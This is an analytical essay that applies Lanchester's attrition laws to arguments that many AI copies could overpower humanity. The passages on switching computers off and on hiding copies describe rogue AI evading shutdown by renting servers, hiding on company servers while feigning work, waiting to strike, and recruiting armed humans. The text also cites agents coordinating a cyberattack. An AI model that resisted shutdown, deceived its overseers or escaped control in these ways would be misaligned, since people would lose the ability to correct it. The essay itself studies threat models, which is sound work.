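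The result depends heavily on how much computation training is assumed to take. If training human-level AI takes 10²⁸ calculations and running each copy takes as many as before, the same sum gives only about three million copies. Karnofsky's training run of 10³⁰ calculations is also very large by present standards. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, by the end of 2025. Working together at 30 per cent of their top speed, all of those chips would need more than two and a half years to complete the run.

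More recent estimates start from the hardware that companies have or expect to have. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He compares the result to a country of 50 million geniuses. The *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI development scenario AI 2027, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6 per cent of its computing power.

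Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) instead estimated what one company could do with the model it already had, GPT-5. OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A person thinks at about 240,000 tokens per working day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used far more tokens than that to do a day's worth of human programming, which lowered the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods and settled on seven million.

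| Estimate | Hardware | Copies | Human equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Computing power of one very large training run, used over a year | 300 million | 300 million |
| Amodei | One training cluster, about 2027 | Millions, at 10–100 times human speed | Tens to hundreds of millions |
| AI 2027 | 6 per cent of one company's computing power, end of 2027 | 1 million, at 50 times human speed | 50 million |
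| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, late 2025 | Not estimated | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |

The last row, which covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, comes to about 15 digital workers per H100. At that rate, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could have supported nearly 300 million digital workers, though the error range runs from 17 million to 12 billion. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of computing power to triple again in 2026.

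Forecasters have predicted reasonably well how many AI copies could run at once. *Counting AGIs* (2024) quotes a prediction by the researcher Tom Davidson that about three million copies of GPT-5 could run in parallel, which is within a factor of three of Epoch AI's later estimate. So Karnofsky's claim that AI workers could number in the hundreds of millions is plausible, but they would not necessarily have the fighting strength of hundreds of millions of people.

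### What a copy has to control before it counts

Lanchester's equations count things that can destroy an enemy and that the enemy can destroy. A copy that only writes computer code can do nothing to a tank, so it is not a unit in this sense. It becomes part of one when it controls a weapon. (Most people are not units either, so comparing the number of copies with the world's population overstates both sides.)

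*Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes exercises at the RAND Corporation about a robot insurgency, in which AI systems control robots, drones, and water and power systems. In an attrition model, the robots and drones would count as units, but the model has no term for control of water and power, which could do enormous harm without any fighting.

Suppose ten million copies control 1,000 armed drones, and people control 2,000. Each drone can attack repeatedly until an enemy destroys it, and the AI's drones are three times as effective because their pilots are better. Under the square law, the fighting strengths are

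AI: 3 × 1,000² = 3,000,000

people: 2,000² = 4,000,000

People win with 1,000 drones left. Raising the number of AI copies to 100 million does not change the outcome if each drone already has all the pilots and planners it can use. If the AI side instead gets another 1,000 drones, its strength rises to 12 million and it wins with about 1,630 drones left.

More copies can help if they improve the drones' effectiveness, for example by analysing camera images or planning routes. A generous assumption is that effectiveness rises in proportion to the number of copies behind each machine. With C copies, M machines and a constant k, the fighting strength under the square law is then

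k × (C/M) × M² = kCM

Doubling the number of copies doubles the strength, whereas the square law would quadruple it if the copies were fighters. Without machines, the strength is zero however many copies there are. Strength also cannot keep rising in proportion to the number of copies, because a drone can carry only so much ammunition and fly only so fast.

A large population of copies could still matter a lot over a longer period, because the copies could acquire more machines. Karnofsky suggests that they might take over military equipment, run factories or recruit people with weapons. His argument is therefore strongest as a claim about resources, which he mentions alongside numbers. Hundreds of millions of skilled workers could eventually arm a very large force, but factories take time to build, and the side that already has the weapons keeps its advantage until that force is armed.

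### Whether speed works like numbers

Multiplying a million copies by 50 times human speed gives 50 million human equivalents. This is reasonable for work that people could divide among themselves, such as checking many separate programs for errors. In a fight under the square law, the two are not the same. If speed makes each copy's machine 50 times as effective, a million such machines have a strength of

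50 × (1 million)² = 50 trillion

while 50 million ordinary ones have a strength of

(50 million)² = 2,500 trillion.

Under the square law, treating speed as extra numbers overstates strength by a factor of 50. Converting tanks into equivalent soldiers and then squaring the total makes the same mistake. One fast machine can do the work of 50 slow ones, but the enemy needs to hit it only once. Under the linear law there is no overstatement, because a million fast machines and 50 million slow ones both have a strength of 50 million.

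If the enemy attacks the computers instead, having faster copies may be equivalent to having more of them, because running a copy faster takes more chips. If a million fast copies use as many chips as 50 million slow ones, the enemy has to destroy the same amount of hardware in both cases.

Thinking 50 times as fast is also unlikely to make a weapon 50 times as effective. Amodei notes that the physical world may limit how quickly the fast AI copies he describes can act. Suppose a drone takes 60 seconds to find and destroy a target, and spends six of them making decisions. Making those decisions 50 times as fast cuts the total to about 54 seconds, so the drone becomes only 11 per cent more effective. If decisions took up 30 of the 60 seconds, the same speed-up would nearly double the drone's effectiveness, but even faster decisions could never more than double it.

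Speed may be worth more before the fighting starts. A side that plans faster can choose when to attack and strike before its opponent has agreed on a response, and firing first gives a large advantage in Hughes's model of missile exchanges. Speed should also matter more on the internet, where attackers do not have to wait for weapons or troops to travel.

### AI without bodies

Karnofsky argues, against a common objection, that AI systems could hurt people without having bodies. He says they could operate robots and military equipment remotely, make money, and pay or persuade people to act for them. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who could reach Earth only through the internet, and thinks everyone would rightly worry about them. Amodei adds that AI could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, and that people already do a great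 deal on behalf of others they have never met.

These replies show that AI copies can do harm without bodies, but not that every copy counts as a fighter. If the copies recruit 10,000 armed people, an attrition model should count those recruits rather than the copies, and use whichever of Lanchester's laws suits the terrain and the recruits' weapons. Neither law applies until there are recruits or machines to fight.

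### Switching the computers off

People could also turn off the computers. Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder the AI systems, but expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe. They could persuade human allies to rent servers for them, or stay on a company's servers while appearing to do its work. They might also set up a headquarters with enough weapons that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

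He also doesn't expect warning signs to solve the problem. In civil wars and revolutions, rebels often avoid hopeless early attacks and then act together when they see an opportunity. Waiting especially helps copies that multiply, because they become harder to stop. But people can switch off a waiting population without a fight if they find out in time.

If people know where the copies are and the copies have no weapons, people lose nobody by shutting them down. Lanchester's equations are useful only when the copies can fight back.

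### Many copies in a few buildings

Lanchester's square law assumes that each shot destroys at most one unit, so a larger force takes longer to destroy. That assumption doesn't hold for AI copies running in the same data centre, because cutting power to the building stops them all at once.

Suppose 100 million copies run in 50 data centres, and people can disable five centres a day. The copies would last ten days. Doubling the number in each centre would not make them last longer, because losses are proportional to the copies' own numbers, as under the logarithmic law. If the copies were instead spread over a million small sites, disabling all the sites at five a day would take almost 550 years.

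Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These five companies could therefore switch off most of the world's AI chips, but only if their control systems still worked and they were willing to stop running their businesses. A few bombs might not achieve the same result, because each company has many data centres.

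Karnofsky recognises that concentration endangers the AI systems, and suggests that they could keep a huge population in a small space, perhaps underground, or split up among several headquarters. Splitting up is better protection. The first suggestion seems weak because a single site still depends on electricity and cooling, and by hiding there the AI systems would give up most of the world's chips.

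Data centres are also hard to attack for a reason unrelated to attrition. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that many may be inside cities, so bombing them could kill large numbers of people. The attackers would hold back to spare civilians on their own side.

### Copies that hide

Copies on ordinary computers around the world would be more like Deitchman's guerrillas, because people would have to search for them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three drastic responses to a rogue AI that has spread worldwide: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools against it.

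The pulse is a form of area fire. If one computer in 10,000 contains a copy, a pulse that disables ten million computers hits about 1,000 that contain copies and 9,999,000 others, including some in hospitals and water plants. Shutting down the internet also affects everyone, and it may leave the copies running, though unable to coordinate. A tool that recognises the copies comes closest to aimed fire. As in fighting insurgents who live among civilians, a little good information could help more than a lot of extra force.

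Hiding also limits the copies. A model small enough to run on household devices is less capable than one in a data centre, and copies that send a lot of data to each other are easier to find. The population that could safely hide may therefore be much smaller or weaker than the one in Karnofsky's calculation.

### Shared weaknesses

Copies of the same model have the same flaws. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that people find an input that disables every copy. A million copies are then no safer than a thousand, because all of them fail together or none do. If each copy instead had an independent 20 per cent chance of failing, a large force would be almost certain to keep about 80 per cent of its members. Neither of Lanchester's laws describes a flaw that affects the whole force.

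Karnofsky does not answer this objection directly. A partial answer is that a large population of AI copies could research its own weaknesses and create varied successors. That would make the successors safer but might also give them different goals, making cooperation less certain.

People also share weaknesses. Goldstein notes that biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on AI systems. A pathogen could therefore kill vast numbers of people without harming any AI copies, and Karnofsky includes biological weapons among the things a hidden AI population might develop. This is one way AI could defeat humanity without outnumbering it.

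### Rival AI systems

If many companies and governments have AI, their systems might keep each other in check, but Karnofsky replies that this balance of power does not help people if the systems share goals and cooperate against them. He is right if the systems do cooperate, but his conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If half of the AI systems stay loyal to people, the side opposing people is smaller and the side defending them is stronger.

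Suppose the square law applies and a united AI force has three times humanity's fighting strength. If the AI force splits into five equal groups that humanity can fight one at a time, their combined strength is only 3/5 of humanity's, and humanity wins with 63 per cent of its force left.

A model that leaves more to chance gives a less dramatic result. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, represent a conflict as a series of battles along a line, with the front moving one place after each battle. Each side may be united or split into parts, and the chance of winning a battle depends on the strengths of the two parts fighting it. A side loses the war when the enemy has pushed it back through all its parts. If the AI side is three times as strong and both sides are united, humanity wins 25 per cent of the time. If the AI side splits into five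 parts while humanity stays united, humanity's chance rises to 42 per cent. Humanity is then more likely to win each battle, but it has to win five more than it loses, and a defeat in the first battle ends the war.

Park and Tegmark also show that a side's best strategy against a strong enough opponent is to unite completely. They designed the model for a political struggle between people who want to restrict AI and people who want it to replace human workers, so it applies to a war with AI only by analogy.

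Numbers help little without coordination. Goldstein cites an example by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of 20 faces a man with six bullets. The mob could easily overpower him, but nobody wants to be among the first six. Copies might overcome this problem more easily than people, because a copy that expects its developer or allies to restore it from a saved file may have less to fear from being shut down. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents that had discovered a way to communicate joined a single cyberattack, so coordination on that scale is possible.

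### Fights over the internet

A cyberattack differs from a battle because the attackers usually survive. Defenders who detect an intruder can block its access and repair the damage, but the copy that sent the commands may be running in another country. The attackers therefore suffer almost no attrition, and extra copies mainly give them more attempts rather than protecting each other as extra riflemen do.

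Suppose each copy has one chance in 1,000 per day of finding a way into a particular system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N copies succeeds is

1 − 0.999^N

If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent with 1,000 copies and over 99 per cent with 5,000. Another million copies would add almost nothing. Identical copies may also make the same mistakes or look in the same places, which would make extra copies even less useful. If the system has no flaw that the model can find, no number of copies will get in.

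Defenders can use AI to search for flaws as well, and they will probably have more of it. But one flaw can be enough for an attacker. Suppose defenders run 100 times as many equally good copies and repair each flaw as soon as they find it. They then find any given flaw first with a probability of 100/101, or about 99 per cent. If there are 500 flaws and any one of them would let the attackers in, the chance that the defenders find all 500 first is

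(100/101)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.7 per cent

so the attackers almost certainly get in somewhere. Having 100 times the numbers does not save the defenders. On the other hand, a single repair can protect millions of computers, and a system with several independent layers of defence requires the attackers to find several flaws. The outcome depends more on how people build and maintain the systems than on the number of copies on either side.

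People may also not know whom to fight, whereas Lanchester's equations assume that both sides know who the enemy is. In RAND's exercises, participants playing senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's summary of *Infinite Potential*, the participants needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

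### Whether people and AI would fight

Even if AI systems and people had conflicting goals, they might not go to war. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, notes that most conflicts between states end without fighting, because war destroys things that both sides want. He then asks whether people could make a deal with AI that has roughly human-level power, can plan, and has different goals from theirs.

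He uses the bargaining model of war. Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so any division that gives each more than 0.4 is better for both than war. In general, the range of such divisions is as wide as the share of the resources that a war would destroy.

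A deal becomes impossible if the two sides are too optimistic. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a war. Together they would demand 1.12, more than there is to divide.

Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. Scores on tests of AI ability do not translate into a chance of military victory, and there is no past war of this kind to learn from. People may also find it hard to take AI seriously as an opponent. The attrition laws add another reason, because two sides could agree on how many drones each has and how good they are, yet expect different winners if one applies the square law and the other the linear law.

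Another obstacle to a deal is that AI keeps improving, so people could not trust it to keep to today's terms once it was stronger. Suppose the resources are worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war in either year would destroy 20 per cent of the resources from then on and give the winner the rest. If the AI side's chance of winning is 10 per cent this year, people can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 from fighting immediately. If its chance rises to 90 per cent next year, it can insist on at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 that year, which leaves people with no more than 0.28. Even if the AI side gives up everything this year, people get at most 1.28 by waiting, so they do better by attacking now.

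A smaller shift need not lead to war. If the AI side's chance of winning rises only from 30 to 70 per cent, people can expect 1.12 from fighting now but up to 1.44 from waiting. Copying could make the shift large and fast, since a force that doubles every few days can go from weak to dominant before negotiations finish.

Goldstein also argues that a war with AI systems would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each side has its own to protect. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, so people would have nothing similar to spare in return. He illustrates the problem with a game in which each side does best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. With his payoffs, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

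To make war less likely, he suggests better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast they grow, and trade between people and AI. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, to create a border to respect. This could make a war easier to limit, but it would also give the AI systems the secure base that Karnofsky thinks they would need.

The argument applies only while both sides would lose heavily in a war. Goldstein excludes AI that is vastly more powerful than humanity, because it would have little reason to bargain. How soon AI reaches that point depends partly on which attrition law applies. If two forces have equally effective units and one outnumbers the other ten to one, the larger force loses 10 per cent of its units in a fight to the finish under the linear law, but only 0.5 per cent under the square law.

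### Small forces that conquered large states

Some people who worry about AI point out that conquerors have not always needed large numbers. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 Spaniards captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in modern Peru, although he had an army of perhaps 80,000 nearby. If that whole army had fought, each Spaniard would have needed to be about 480 times as effective as an Inca soldier under the linear law, and more than 225,000 times under the square law.

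Atahualpa's army did not fight. The Spaniards ambushed him in a town square, where he had come with several thousand mostly unarmed attendants, and then used him as a hostage. The case shows how little the total size of a state's army can matter when its leaders are taken by surprise. It is consistent with Lanchester's laws, which apply only to units in action.

Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. When he besieged and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards but tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had also killed a large part of the city's population.

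Allies and surprise could make up for an AI side's shortage of armed machines. People who joined it would bring their own weapons, and a few well-placed copies might be more useful in recruiting them than millions of others. The number of copies alone therefore does not determine how strong or dangerous the AI side would be.

These conquests are famous partly because they succeeded. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four members of his expedition are known to have survived. The successes show that a small force can defeat a large state, but they are poor evidence of how often small forces would win.
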